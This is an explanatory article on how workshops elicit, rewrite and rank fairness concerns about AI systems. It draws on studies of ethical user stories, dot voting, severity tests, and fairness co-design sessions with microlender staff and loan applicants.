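Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland use the term "ethical user stories" for a broader version that does not require a protected attribute. They often begin with ECCOLA, their deck of 21 cards in eight themes, such as transparency, data and accountability. A team picks the cards relevant to its project, keeps them at hand while it works, and afterwards checks whether it has done what it planned.

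*Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories in SMART terminal* (Halme, Agbese and colleagues, 2021) describes using the cards in an industry project to digitalise port terminals. The workshop on passenger traffic covered five cards, including ones on privacy, system safety and traceability. Participants, mainly from the project's companies and research institutes, discussed each card for about ten minutes in small online groups and put notes on a whiteboard. University researchers, mostly doctoral students, later turned the notes into user stories with acceptance criteria.

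The 193 notes about passengers yielded 125 stories. The other notes were too vague to use, and some consisted of a single word. Halme and colleagues put the usable share of notes at 65 per cent by dividing stories by notes, but some notes produced two stories, so the true share may have been lower. A one-word note may have made sense to the group that had just discussed the subject for ten minutes, but the story writers had not necessarily heard that discussion, and they reported that it was hard to write without knowing the context.

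The study sets many of the original notes beside the stories, which makes it possible to see what changed. The table paraphrases three examples.

| Workshop note | User story | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Customers should know why the port is processing their car, and what information it takes | A passenger wants to know what information the port processes, so as to feel safe and informed | The passenger receives an explanation before entering the port, for example when booking |
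| What happens to passengers who refuse permission? Do they lose access to the service? | A booking manager wants passengers to accept the terms before they book, so that nobody breaks the law | Passengers cannot finish buying a ticket until they accept the terms and the minimum data collection |
| Tracing vehicles and the people in them | A security officer wants AI to help track a face for the police, so that staff can stop the person in the terminal | The video system can search for a person by photograph or a car by number plate |

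The first story matches the note and gives a developer a definite task. The second almost reverses the original concern. Somebody asked what would happen to people who refused, and the resulting requirement stops them from buying a ticket. The writers needed a role with a wish that software could fulfil, and a booking manager's wish is easier to fulfil than that of a passenger who wants to travel without giving up personal data. The third story would be useful to the police, but a privacy campaigner might list the same feature as a harm.

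Several of the story writers enjoyed the work, and some found it easier once they stopped thinking about ethics and just wrote stories. That is encouraging for busy developers, but it may also explain why a face-tracking feature was included in the ethical requirements. Some writers felt the process was unfinished because nobody had arranged for the project's partners to check the stories.

### How much of a requirement reaches the reader?

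Neither project measured how much of a concern is lost when someone rewrites it as a story, but research on ordinary software requirements gives some idea. Kuhail and Lauesen (2022), in *User Story Quality in Practice*, asked professional analysts to specify a support system for a hotline, using a report from a real project that listed 30 issues the customer wanted to deal with. Eight analysts replied, all with user stories. According to IT University of Copenhagen's *The user story experiment*, a web page that reproduces the replies, all eight said they had covered everything. They covered 10 of the 30 issues on average, and the best reply covered 13. Many stories specified something the customer definitely did not want. An older specification, organised around the customer's problems, covered 29 of the issues.

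The abstract of *User Story Quality in Practice* concludes that relying on the stories "would have been a disaster". This is a little hard on the format, because the experiment tested the card without the conversation that should follow it. The researchers had invited questions, but none of the analysts asked any. The hotline's staff had also reviewed the older specification, but not the eight replies. For a workshop on harms, the analysts' confidence is more worrying, because people looking at a full board may feel just as sure that they have thought of everything.

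Dalpiaz and Sturm ran a controlled experiment with 118 students to compare user stories with use cases, which are numbered lists of the steps that a user and a system take together. The students read requirements for two systems and drew diagrams of the main concepts and how they were related. For the more complex system, 48 per cent of what students drew matched the model answer when they worked from user stories, against 43 per cent when they worked from use cases. For the simpler system, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

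Repetition also affected what the students noticed. The concept "usage metric" appeared once in the stories and four times in the use cases. Only 31 per cent of the students reading the stories included it in their diagrams, compared with 69 per cent of those reading the use cases. Dalpiaz and Sturm think that starting every story with a role helped students to identify the people involved. A harm that appears on only one card does not have the advantage of repetition.

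Later studies suggest that the notation matters less than other factors. *On deriving conceptual models from user requirements* (2021) adds a second experiment, run over several weeks, in which the way people went about the task and the complexity of the system had more effect than the choice between stories and use cases. In *On the impact of using different templates on creating and understanding user stories*, Gralha, Pereira and colleagues tested four versions of the template on 41 people and found that none was clearly better than the others. None of these experiments was about harms, but they give organisers little reason to spend time polishing a template's wording.

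### One harm, rewritten

An invented case shows what a user story includes and leaves out. Grace cleans an office at night. The door camera fails to recognise her on about one shift in 20, because its makers trained it on few dark-skinned faces. Each time, she waits for a guard, the log records her as late, and her agency docks her pay. Her lighter-skinned colleagues rarely have this problem.

Written as a user story, this becomes "As a dark-skinned employee, I want the door system to recognise me accurately so that it does not record me as late." The story meets both of Bano's rules, and a developer could start on it immediately by collecting more varied photographs and measuring the errors.

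However, the story no longer includes the comparison with Grace's colleagues. Over 240 shifts a year, a failure rate of 5 per cent locks her out 12 times. If the camera misses a colleague once in 1,000 shifts, that person has to wait for the guard about once every four years. If the team's acceptance criterion is that the system must recognise employees at least 95 per cent of the time, the system passes for both of them and the unfairness remains. The team would need a criterion that compares the groups, but nothing in the story prompts anyone to write one.

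The user story also leaves out the rest of Grace's night. The team could write more stories, such as one about correcting the log, but each would enter the backlog as a separate item, and the team might build the first and postpone the others. Dalpiaz and Sturm cite earlier research that found separately written stories do not clearly show how they depend on one another. Grace's story would also read much the same whether she lost two minutes or her job.

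### Objections to the whole system

Some people think no office should scan faces, even with a better door system. One of them could write, "As an employee, I want the company not to install face recognition so that I can go to work without handing over biometric data." Developers cannot build a feature from this story. It also fails Bano's first rule because it mentions no protected attribute, and it fails the second if the project owner decides on features but cannot cancel the product.

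A helpful facilitator might suggest a version that the team can use, such as "As an employee who objects to face scans, I want to enter with a card." That is a good requirement, and a card reader would also help Grace. But the new story presupposes that the company will install the cameras. The employee could instead write as a Muslim woman who veils. That story would pass the first rule, but it would turn an objection on everyone's behalf into a special request from one group. In both cases the company gets another feature to consider and no record that somebody opposed the project.

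The union representatives at the Örebro railway shop were in a similar position in the 1970s. They sat on management's project groups but could not get the basic question onto the agenda. A backlog is arguably the wrong place to decide whether a product should exist, but participants then need another place to raise the question, preferably before anyone hands out the story cards.

### People who never touch the system

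Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, call affected people "AI impacted subjects", and the user story template can be used for them too. SE-ML's *Specify Responsible AI Requirements Before Development Begins* advises machine-learning teams to ask who could suffer from a wrong prediction. Its example is a loan applicant from a historically under-served group who expects a decision that is explainable and "free from proxy discrimination" (discrimination through a stand-in such as a postcode). Few applicants would put it that way, but the story is written from the point of view of someone the system could harm.

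Story writers easily slip back into the viewpoint of the person operating the system. Bano and colleagues publish twelve of the experts' stories about the medical assistant, and all twelve are in the voices of people who operate it, not patients. GPT-4's six published stories are also in the voices of staff, though four concern patients' cultures, beliefs or gender identities.

In one of the experts' stories, a doctor with Sri Lankan patients wants to say only a couple of parts of a long name and have the assistant fill in the rest. This would save time, but if two patients on the ward share those parts, the assistant could open the wrong record.

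The patient's version might read, "As a patient with a long name, I want the assistant to identify me by my full name so that I do not get someone else's medicine." This is an improvement because a team can build and test it, but the patient may not know that the assistant exists. Somebody else wrote the "I want", and probably no patient will be there to confirm that the feature works. The story also doesn't show that the doctor's short cut created the danger. The two cards could end up at opposite ends of the board, and a room full of doctors might well prefer the short cut.

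### Misuse cases and plain statements

Other formats start from the harm. One is the misuse case, which comes from security engineering and which Guttorm Sindre and Andreas Opdahl set out in a 2005 article. It describes, step by step, how someone could use a system to do damage, so that designers can add countermeasures. For example, a manager opens the door-access log, filters it by name, notices that one employee leaves early every Tuesday for medical treatment, and passes that person over for promotion. Designers could counter this by showing managers only weekly totals.

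A misuse case would show the conflict between the manager and the smoker, which their separate stories don't show. It is less suited to Grace's problem, because nobody misuses the door when the camera fails to recognise her. Many AI harms similarly occur when a system does what its owners intended, but does it worse for some people than for others.

A plain harm statement is more flexible than a user story. It describes who suffers, what happens, under what conditions and with what result: "The camera locks out dark-skinned night staff about 12 times a year each, and they lose pay. It hardly ever locks out anyone else." It can include comparisons, bystanders and harms that no single organisation controls. People can also use it to object to the whole system, and they can write one without learning a format. However, it does not specify what the team should change.

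The main argument for user stories is that they turn ethical concerns into requirements, in a form the development team already uses. In *Making ethics practical*, Halme and colleagues argue that a concern needs to become a requirement to influence the product, because developers work from requirements, and ethical principles and professional codes have had little effect on them. They developed this approach from 689 stories by students and people in industry. CSIRO's *RAI User Story*, a guide to stories about responsible AI, adds that a team can trace such a requirement back to its origin and forward to the finished software. According to CSIRO, however, the stories are hard to manage on large projects, can reflect their writers' biases, and can miss concerns altogether.

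The argument is sound, but it depends on somebody putting the stories into the backlog. The SEEK participants wrote stories too, and months later none of those interviewed could recall seeing the workshop's notes. Even in the backlog, a story is unlikely to change anything without a test and an owner. The 689 stories are good evidence that people can write them, but no evidence that the resulting software does less harm.

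A workshop can use more than one format. Participants can first state the harm in their own words, and the team can then write as many stories as are needed to address it, keeping the original statement attached. The port researchers did something similar by publishing notes and stories side by side. Without the notes, readers could not tell that the booking manager's story began with a question about passengers who refuse.

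### Translating lay concerns at Aston University

A project at Aston University in Birmingham let the public use everyday language and had specialists help translate it. In *Sustainable Urban Mobility*, Patelli, Ekárt and colleagues (2025) describe three workshops about a planned AI system that would recommend routes to travellers and advise transport authorities, businesses and policymakers. Ten of the 17 participants in the first workshop were members of the public, and the others worked in traffic administration, industry (including a family bakery) and policy.

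After a demonstration of the traffic-prediction software, groups filled in drawings of trees. The trunk was a transport problem, the roots were its causes and the branches were possible solutions. The fruit showed the effects of those solutions, healthy for benefits and wormy for unintended harm. Groups then swapped tables and commented on one another's trees. Unlike an ordinary user story, the exercise prompted people to think about what their proposals might do to others.

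The trees became a standard requirements document with 18 entries, each with a priority and ways of measuring success. At the second workshop, 12 specialists tightened the wording and designed the system. At the third, the stakeholders, including some newcomers, could approve, alter or reverse the specialists' changes to the measures, which gave them a chance to catch the kind of distortion found in the port stories. They then judged how likely the design was to meet each requirement.

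One requirement, a response to a wormy fruit, was that the system must cater for everyone, including neurodivergent, elderly, financially vulnerable and technology-averse people. The document gives it the top priority, "must have", but the stakeholders thought the design was unlikely to meet it. They believed the prediction software could do little about inclusion and that the user interface was a better place to deal with it.

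The measures for this requirement are also weaker than they look. One requires the number of users from each group to rise every month. A rise in elderly users does not show how many elderly people cannot use the app at all, or how it affects residents of a quiet street that it has turned into a short cut. The other is a survey of representative samples from each group, which could reach some of the people left out if the organisers look beyond existing users.

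To make the system more inclusive, the stakeholders proposed adding data from people's other apps and wearable devices so that it could, for instance, tailor its advice to a wheelchair user. They noted that this would require extra privacy safeguards. Patelli and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguities in the requirements exercise complicated the specialists' work. In a later set of slides, *Co-Developing Responsible AI With People, For People*, Patelli suggests trying role play and storyboards in future sessions. The low rating for inclusion is a forecast, and nobody has yet been able to check it because the three workshops produced a blueprint rather than a working app.

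## How does a group decide which concerns come first?

The requirements document from the Aston workshops had 18 entries, and a workshop on harms can easily fill a board with more cards than that. A development team may address only a few before its plans change, so someone has to rank the cards, and the method they use can change which harm ranks first.

### Five ways to rank a board

Dot voting is the simplest method. In Healthcare Improvement Scotland's guide *Dot voting*, last updated in 2025, the organiser displays the options on a wall and gives each person a set number of stickers. People put their stickers beside the options they prefer, and the organiser counts them. The vote can take as little as a couple of minutes, and people using an online whiteboard can give a thumbs-up instead. Organisers can also number the stickers, so that a first choice counts for more than a third. Or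 they can give each type of participant a different colour, which lets a project leader see whether engineers and customers wanted different things. The organiser also has to decide whether one person may put several dots on the same card, since this would let someone with five dots outvote four colleagues who each put one dot on another card.

Software teams often sort requirements into "must", "should" and "could", usually with a fourth category for things they will not do this time. The group agrees on a deadline, takes each card in turn, and asks what would happen if the team released the product without it. If the release would be unlawful or unsafe, the card is a must. If users could cope for a while, it is a should, and if they would merely welcome the change, it is a could. This makes people talk about consequences, but anyone who suspects that "should" means "never" will call everything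 a must. A facilitator can limit the musts to what the team has time to finish. Even then, a must is not guaranteed to be met. At Aston, inclusion was a "must have", but the stakeholders thought the design was unlikely to deliver it.

Risk managers usually score each concern for likelihood and severity, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores. Suppose a job summary that omits the working hours gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for severity, a product of 8. A fake advertisement that tricks a candidate into sending identity documents gets 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, a product of 5, so the missing hours come first. But these severity scores make identity theft only two and a half times as bad as a missing detail. If the group thinks it is ten times as bad, severity scores of 1 and 10 give 4 × 1 = 4 for the missing hours and 1 × 10 = 10 for the fake advertisement, and the order reverses.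 The group has guessed all of these scores, even though they look more exact than a row of dots.

In pairwise comparison, each person sees two cards at a time and picks the more urgent one. The cards picked most often go to the top. Each choice is easy, but 15 cards make 105 pairs, so a group usually needs software that can estimate the full order from a sample of those pairs.

A group can also negotiate until everyone accepts the ranking. Participants explain their preferences, hear objections and revise the ranking. One person can block it, which protects minorities but also rewards stubbornness.

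### What the votes at SEEK add up to

The SEEK workshop used thumbs-up votes. The snapshot that Bano and colleagues published has 15 stories about job summaries, which received 35 votes in total. A hirer's wish for an accurate summary that attracts diverse candidates received the most votes, six, and a job seeker's wish to personalise the summaries came second with four.

Neither of those stories names a particular group of people, and nor do two others, one from a responsible-AI leader (three votes) and one from a hirer who wants to change a summary quickly (two votes). These four stories drew 15 votes, about 3.8 each. The other 11 all name a specific group, such as mature-age job seekers or people who need a visa, and together they drew 20 votes, about 1.8 each.

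The 11 stories competed with one another for votes, and several were requests for much the same thing, so the votes for individual stories don't necessarily show that SEEK's employees cared less about minorities than about hirers. The table adds up the votes for similar stories. Its last three rows overlap.

| Stories counted together | Number of stories | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The leading hirer's story | 1 | 6 |
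| Disability and health | 3 | 7 |
| Migration and language | 4 | 8 |
| Any request to know whether a job suits the person's circumstances | 9 | 17 |

The three stories on disability and health received three, two and two votes, so together they received more than the leading story. Nearly half of all votes went to stories about people who wanted to know whether a job would suit their health, their visa or their children's school hours, but this shared request was spread across nine cards, none of which stood out. Some voters may also have backed the personalisation story because it would help the disabled job seeker, the migrant and the mother. That would be a sensible use of a vote, but it would make the totals understate interest in those three people's needs.

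The seven votes for the three stories on disability and health may have come from fewer than seven people, since one person may have voted for all three. Bano and colleagues do not give the voting rules. If each person could vote for a story only once, six people backed the leading story, but if people could give a story several votes, it may have had only two or three supporters. The figure also shows only some of the stories, and the missing ones could change the order.

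Healthcare Improvement Scotland advises organisers to group similar options before a vote, partly because too many choices overwhelm people. This would have reduced the vote splitting at SEEK, but it gives considerable power to whoever does the grouping. As the table shows, disability, migration or information about jobs in general could each have overtaken the hirer's story, depending on which cards the facilitator grouped. A merged card can also hide real differences, since wheelchair access and school hours need different information from employers. One answer is to vote on the groups, then on the cards within the winning group.

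### A grave harm to a few people

A dot vote shows how many people in the room put a card among their top choices, but not how severe the harm would be or how many people outside the room would suffer it. Each participant gets the same number of dots, so someone who has watched a relative lose their savings to a fake employer has no more say than someone who would mildly prefer shorter summaries.

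A small workshop may include nobody from a minority group. If a group makes up 5 per cent of the population, ten people chosen at random will include none of its members about 60 per cent of the time. Participants can vote for concerns that affect others, and SEEK's employees gave most of their votes to stories about specific groups. But they had to guess how serious each problem was for the people concerned.

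Human-rights practice starts from severity instead. Under the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company that cannot deal with everything at once should begin with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreversible. Severity has three parts: how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and how far it can be remedied. A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. Under the UN human rights office's guidance, a low probability does not cancel out high severity, as it can when the two scores are multiplied.

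The next table applies this test to three of the SEEK stories. The judgements are illustrative assumptions and do not come from SEEK.

| Story | Votes | How grave? | How many people? | Can anyone put it right? | Order by severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hirer wants an accurate summary that attracts diverse candidates | 6 | Mild: some candidates overlook a vacancy | Many | Mostly, because the hirer can correct the text | 3 |
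| A disabled person wants relevant information in the summary | 3 | Moderate: the person misses suitable jobs or spends far longer searching | Fewer | Partly, because the full advertisement is available until the vacancy closes | 2 |
| A candidate from a racial minority wants to question and report suspicious advertisements | 2 | Serious: the advertiser may be abusive or fraudulent | Few | Hardly, once the candidate has handed over documents or suffered abuse | 1 |

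The order is now the reverse of the vote, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. If SEEK already had a good way to report advertisements, the third story would matter much less. If inaccurate summaries steadily discouraged women from applying for well-paid work, the hirer's story would describe a serious and widespread harm and might move to the top. Participants can at least argue about these assumptions one by one, which they can't do when all they have is a count of thumbs-ups.

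The severity test has no formula for weighing a grave harm to ten people against a moderate harm to ten thousand. It also needs evidence from the people at risk, which a group made up of employees may not have. A reasonable compromise is to use the test to pick out harms that look both grave and irreversible. The group sends these to the project leader, however few votes they have, and votes on the rest.

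### Seeing other people's votes

Healthcare Improvement Scotland also warns of a bandwagon effect, in which people add their dots where most others already are. *Biases in Idea Screening* (Jedrzejewski, 2018) looked for this effect among 109 design students at the University of Minnesota. In groups of six or seven, the students spent ten minutes thinking of ways to get children to eat vegetables. They then voted in silence, with ten stickers each, while a facilitator noted the first three ideas to receive a sticker. Those three finished with an average of 3.2 votes, against 1.8 for the other ideas that received any. In a second session three weeks later, on a different topic, the averages were 3.6 and 2.0.

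In both sessions the early ideas therefore ended with about 1.8 times as many votes, but the students may not have been copying one another. Jedrzejewski acknowledges that the early ideas may have been better. An idea that six people like is also more likely to get the first sticker than an idea that one person likes, because any of the six could place it. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads in the thesis suggests that this alone would produce a ratio of about 1.5, even if nobody looked at anyone else's votes, so any bandwagon effect was probably much smaller than the 1.8 ratio suggests.

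Controlled experiments are better evidence that the bandwagon effect exists. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between politically active groups. When they could see poll results, votes for the most popular option rose by 7 per cent on average, at the expense of both minority and moderately popular options. *Social information and bandwagon behaviour in voting* (Bischoff and Egbert, 2024) also reports strong bandwagon behaviour, in an experiment with 418 people. Neither experiment was about AI harms, and neither tested the influence of having a manager in the room, which might be stronger than that of a poll.

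An effect of this size would rarely overturn a clear lead, but workshop votes are often close. On SEEK's board, 13 of the 15 stories had between one and three votes, so a single copied vote could move a story up several places. Jedrzejewski recommends digital voting in which nobody sees the totals until the end. Card order may matter too, because tired readers are likely to pay more attention to the cards they see first. An online tool can easily shuffle the cards for each voter.

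### Negotiating over a credit rating

Secret voting removes one kind of pressure, but people lose the chance to learn from one another. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024) tried both private ranking and open negotiation with 18 people who had no background in AI. The participants had to choose a fairness measure for a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.

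Each participant first spent an hour alone with a researcher and an interactive tool that explained eight measures. They ranked their top three, said how much unfairness they would tolerate, and gave their reasons. The researchers then formed three teams, deliberately mixing people who disagreed. Two teams had six members, and the third had five because one person did not turn up. The teams had an hour to reach a result that every member approved, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

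Three measures dominated the private rankings:

- Conditional statistical parity compares groups only among people who are alike in some relevant way. For example, women and men with the same type of job should be equally likely to get a good rating. Seven people put it first.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's rating would stay the same if their sex, age or another such attribute were different. Six people put it first.
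- Consistency requires similar applicants to receive similar ratings. Five people put it first.

These figures include two people who ranked counterfactual fairness and consistency joint first. Only one participant ranked equal opportunity first, and nobody ranked demographic parity higher than third. Experts widely use both of these measures, which are the two from the earlier shortlist example.

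The teams negotiated in different ways. Team 1 used majority votes to cut the list to two measures, then split three to three between them. After a discussion, it agreed to apply conditional statistical parity to everyone and to use counterfactual fairness as a second check when somebody complained. In Team 2, all six members explained their choices, but nobody changed their mind. A vote also failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result, and it finally combined all three popular measures. In Team 3, two people did most of the arguing in a debate. The team chose the same two measures as Team 1 but put counterfactual fairness first.

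Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that people without training can reach a consensus. They can, but all three teams did so by keeping more than one measure, which the task allowed. A team with time to fix only one problem does not have that option. Combining measures also postpones the hardest decision. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that measures can conflict when developers try to optimise a model for them, and the teams' agreements give the lender little guidance on what to do then.

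The rankings also show how much the procedure matters. Counterfactual fairness had more first choices than consistency. When Luo and colleagues gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency scored 23 and counterfactual fairness 21, both well behind conditional statistical parity at 36. Yet all three teams kept counterfactual fairness, and only one kept consistency. During discussion in Team 1, a member had argued that it would be too complicated to explain which applicants count as similar, a practical objection that the private rankings could not have revealed, however they were counted.

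The study was small and included no loan officers or regulators, who might have been harder to satisfy. Eight participants found the tool mentally demanding. Having everyone rank the measures privately before negotiating is still worth copying. It let the researchers see what each person gave up in the negotiation, and it put quiet members' views on record before the confident speakers began.

### Comparing pairs at a food charity

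In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) combined pairwise comparison with voting. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations to recipients by hand, and 20 per cent of recipients received 70 per cent of donations. The non-profit wanted software to recommend a recipient for each donation, which meant deciding how far volunteers should drive to reach places in greater need.

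The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. In a one-hour session, each made 40 to 50 choices between two invented recipients that differed in travel time, local poverty, the date of their last donation and other factors. Software used the choices to estimate how much weight the person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 who completed every stage, ten thought the software's estimates represented them better and five preferred their own rules.

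For every new donation, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings with a Borda count. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, then B wins with three points, ahead of A with two and C with one. A Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. On a longer list of harms, a concern that everyone ranks second can beat one that half the group ranks first and the other half ranks last. This helps when a charity needs to keep everyone's support, but it could give low priority to a harm that only some participants have experienced.

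Almost all participants wanted some people's votes to count for more. On average they gave 46 per cent of the voting power to the non-profit's staff, 24 per cent to recipient organisations, 19 per cent to volunteers and 11 per cent to donors. Because there were three staff members and eight people from recipient organisations, each staff member had about five times the influence of each person from a recipient organisation. Participants reasoned that the staff knew the whole operation. The same reasoning in a workshop on harms would give the most influence to the people who run the system and less to those it might hurt.

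Lee and colleagues tested the combined model on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipients that received least would have got about 20 per cent of the donations, compared with 5 per cent under the staff's decisions. The typical trip would have been slightly shorter, 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This is impressive for a system that people without programming experience helped to design. But the test was a simulation, and it compared the model with busy staff who often chose whatever was convenient. It did not compare the model with a sensible rule written by a developer alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from participation.

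The question format also affected the answers. One staff member concentrated on travel time when choosing between paired options, because the choices felt like ordinary working decisions, but she gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote a scoring rule. People who eat the donated food did not take part. The non-profit had no contact details for them, and Lee and colleagues thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked, so employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

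Few workshops could copy this method directly, because it suits decisions that come up thousands of times and depend on factors that software can measure. A workshop ranks a board of 15 different harms only once, and a harm such as a demeaning job summary has no measurable factor like travel time. At the pace of Lee and colleagues' sessions, comparing every pair on such a board would take each person more than two hours.

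### The case for dots

The negotiation over credit ratings took two hours per person to settle one question, and the food charity's participants attended up to five sessions each. Most workshop participants cannot spare that much time. A dot vote leaves nearly the whole workshop for describing the harms. 18F's *Dot voting*, a guide from a US government digital team, especially recommends the method for groups that are large or likely to disagree.

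Voting also gives a shy participant as many dots as a talkative one, which is an advantage over open negotiation, where two members of a five-person team could do most of the arguing. Voting works best if managers cannot see who voted for what.

A vote also leaves a clear record. The published snapshot of SEEK's board is incomplete, but each story has a number beside it, so outsiders can regroup the stories and question the order. If someone has already grouped the ideas on an online board, Queensland Government's *Dot voting* suggests copying the board before the vote, which preserves the original. The record does not include people's reasons, as Healthcare Improvement Scotland points out, but a facilitator can ask each voter to add a sentence explaining their first choice.

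Organisers can also keep the simple ballot and change how they count it. Suppose 12 people choose three concerns for the backlog and may vote for as many as they like. Eight of them want A, B and C, and the other four want D. An ordinary count selects A, B and C, so a third of the group gets nothing. Under a proportional rule called the Method of Equal Shares, each person instead gets an equal share of the three places, here a quarter of a place, and supporters of a concern combine their shares to put it on the list. The eight have enough for A and B but not C, and the four have enough for D.

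*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) adapts this rule for citizens' committees that decide which projects to fund. Afterwards, each participant receives a "voting receipt" that shows how their share of the budget was spent. With a similar receipt, the four supporters of D could check that their votes had put it on the list.

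## Which fairness concerns come up, and how does that depend on who takes part?

A group can rank only the concerns that somebody has raised, however it counts its votes. At SEEK, every participant worked for the company. Other researchers have held comparable sessions with loan applicants, schoolteachers, queer AI researchers and heart patients, and each group produced a different list. The lists probably differ because different people notice different problems, but the organisers also gave each group a different exercise, which may explain some of the variation.

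Research on how employees judge their employers' decisions distinguishes three kinds of justice, which are useful for sorting the lists. Distributive justice is about who gets what. Procedural justice is about how the decision was made, including whether the same rules applied to everyone and whether people could understand and influence them. Interactional justice is about how people treat and portray one another during the process.

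A woman who applies for a loan could have three kinds of complaint. She can object to the result if the bank turns her down but lends to a man with the same income and debts. She can object to the procedure if the bank's software marked her down for her postcode and nobody will tell her so. She can also object to how she was treated if the adviser spoke only to her husband, even if she gets the loan. Fairness measures such as demographic parity deal only with the result.

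### Staff at a microlender

Kiva is a US non-profit whose website lets members of the public lend small sums, most often $25, to people who have trouble borrowing elsewhere. By early 2026 it had lent $2.4 billion to 6 million borrowers. Local organisations help borrowers apply, and Kiva's software influences who gets funded by recommending loans to lenders. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three online workshops with nine Kiva employees from five departments, held between December 2024 and June 2025. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions for two to four people. One of the researchers also works at Kiva.

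Participants began by describing a time when they had worried about fairness at work. They then considered which loans to show a new lender who searches the site (in the first session) and which to recommend by email to an existing lender (in the second). They had to make the results as fair as possible for either borrowers or lenders. They listed the relevant factors, chose the three most important, and predicted how putting each one first would affect everybody else.

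Much of the discussion went beyond who gets the money. One employee expected a lender who saw three photographs to choose the large, clear picture of a smiling face, and did not think this was fair. Employees also wanted lenders to understand borrowers' circumstances, but had found that many people do not read long explanations. On procedure, one participant wondered how far Kiva should "play God" by telling lenders which loans matter most. Another suggested copying farmers' markets, where stallholders take turns in the best places.

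The table shows the trade-offs and the indicators that Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues drew from these discussions.

| Kind of justice | Trade-offs | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Interactional | Appealing to lenders' emotions or avoiding bias; giving enough context or too much information | Borrowers' age, gender and other characteristics; the emotion in photographs; the amount and quality of information |
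| Procedural | Promoting certain loans or leaving the choice to lenders; showing a broad selection or one that matches past choices | Each loan's category, size and time remaining; the share of users who search rather than rely on recommendations; users' opinions of the software |
| Distributive | Counting outcomes or asking people whether the outcomes seem fair | The lender's risk compared with the benefit to the borrower; feedback on how fair people find the results |

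Most of these indicators are topics to monitor and are not yet finished measures. For example, Kiva could record whether borrowers smile in their photographs, but it would also have to compare the funding rates of smiling and unsmiling borrowers and decide how large a gap to accept. Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues intend the indicators for a dashboard to start conversations between employees in different departments, a more modest aim than proving that the system is fair.

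The facilitators also asked each workshop to choose three key indicators. The most popular choices were the funding rate of loans close to their deadline or target, and "lender conversion", which participants discussed as the number of lenders who keep coming back. They reasoned that returning lenders would fund more borrowers in future. This is probably true overall, but prioritising lender conversion can work against the borrowers whom lenders tend to overlook.

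Suppose Kiva emails 1,000 lenders. If it shows them loans like the ones they funded before, 300 lend, 270 to popular kinds of borrower and 30 to unpopular kinds. If it shows a wider mix, 240 lend, 160 to popular kinds and 80 to unpopular kinds. The wider mix reduces lending by a fifth, which matters to an employee who has to keep lenders interested, but it more than doubles the chances of a borrower in an unpopular category. One participant recognised this conflict, saying that Kiva cannot get the most people to lend "without privileging some loans over others". Still, people who work for a lending platform would understandably count returning lenders as a sign of fairness, while the unpopular borrower might not.

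### People who borrow

In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) asked 12 people who had applied for loans how they would judge a bank's AI system. Three lived in the USA, five in the UK and four in Japan, and none had special technical or financial knowledge. Each national group met online twice, for two hours each time.

In the first session, participants discussed four invented loan applications. The system accepted Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score who wanted a small loan for a used car. It rejected Jennifer Clary, whose details were almost the same. It also rejected Sadia Mohammed, who had a low income and a part-time job, but accepted Kwame Odejima, who also looked like a risky borrower. The Japanese groups saw similar cases with local names and currency.

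These participants were mainly interested in procedure. They wanted to know what information the system had used, how much each item counted, and how close each decision had been. They worried that it might be using gender or some other attribute they could not see, and a British participant objected to being "stereotyped" by postcode. They also cared about results, and wanted to see acceptance rates and compare similar applicants who had received different decisions. They thought AI might reduce human prejudice, but that some unclear cases needed a person's judgement.

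Nakao and colleagues found no national differences that affected the design of their prototype, but with three to five people per country, they could have detected only a very large difference. They recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and most had a university degree, so the participants may have had more in common with one another than with many people in their own countries.

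*Design Methods for Artificial Intelligence Fairness and Transparency* (Stumpf, Strappelli and colleagues, 2021) presents CoFAIR, a method for other designers based on these workshops. Over two or more workshops, three to six intended users explore the problem, help design a solution and test a prototype. A larger group then tries the result, as a check against designing only for the few people who attended. This group also needs careful selection. Of the 388 people who tried the loan prototype online, two-thirds were men, and about half had some programming experience and familiarity with AI or statistics. Stumpf and colleagues also warn that the method can build participants' biases into the design.

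Some of the researchers behind the credit-rating negotiation described earlier have since let people write their own fairness tests. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), 18 people without AI training each attended an individual session of about 95 minutes in Glasgow. They said in their own words what would make a credit-rating model fair before the researchers explained eight ready-made measures. Participants used an interactive tool to turn their ideas into criteria that a computer could check, and the researchers wrote code for any ideas the tool could not handle.

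The participants produced 47 criteria, and 32 of them went beyond applying a single ready-made measure.

| How participants built the criterion | Criteria | People | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used one ready-made measure | 15 | 8 | Creditworthy unskilled workers should be as likely to get a good rating as other creditworthy people |
| Combined ready-made measures | 8 | 6 | Changing a person's gender must not change the rating, and men and women must be equally likely to get a good one |
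| Created a new measure of results | 6 | 5 | The model should not mistakenly reject too many creditworthy people |
| Made rules about the model's inputs | 18 | 12 | The developers must leave out gender, foreign-worker status and whether the person has a telephone |

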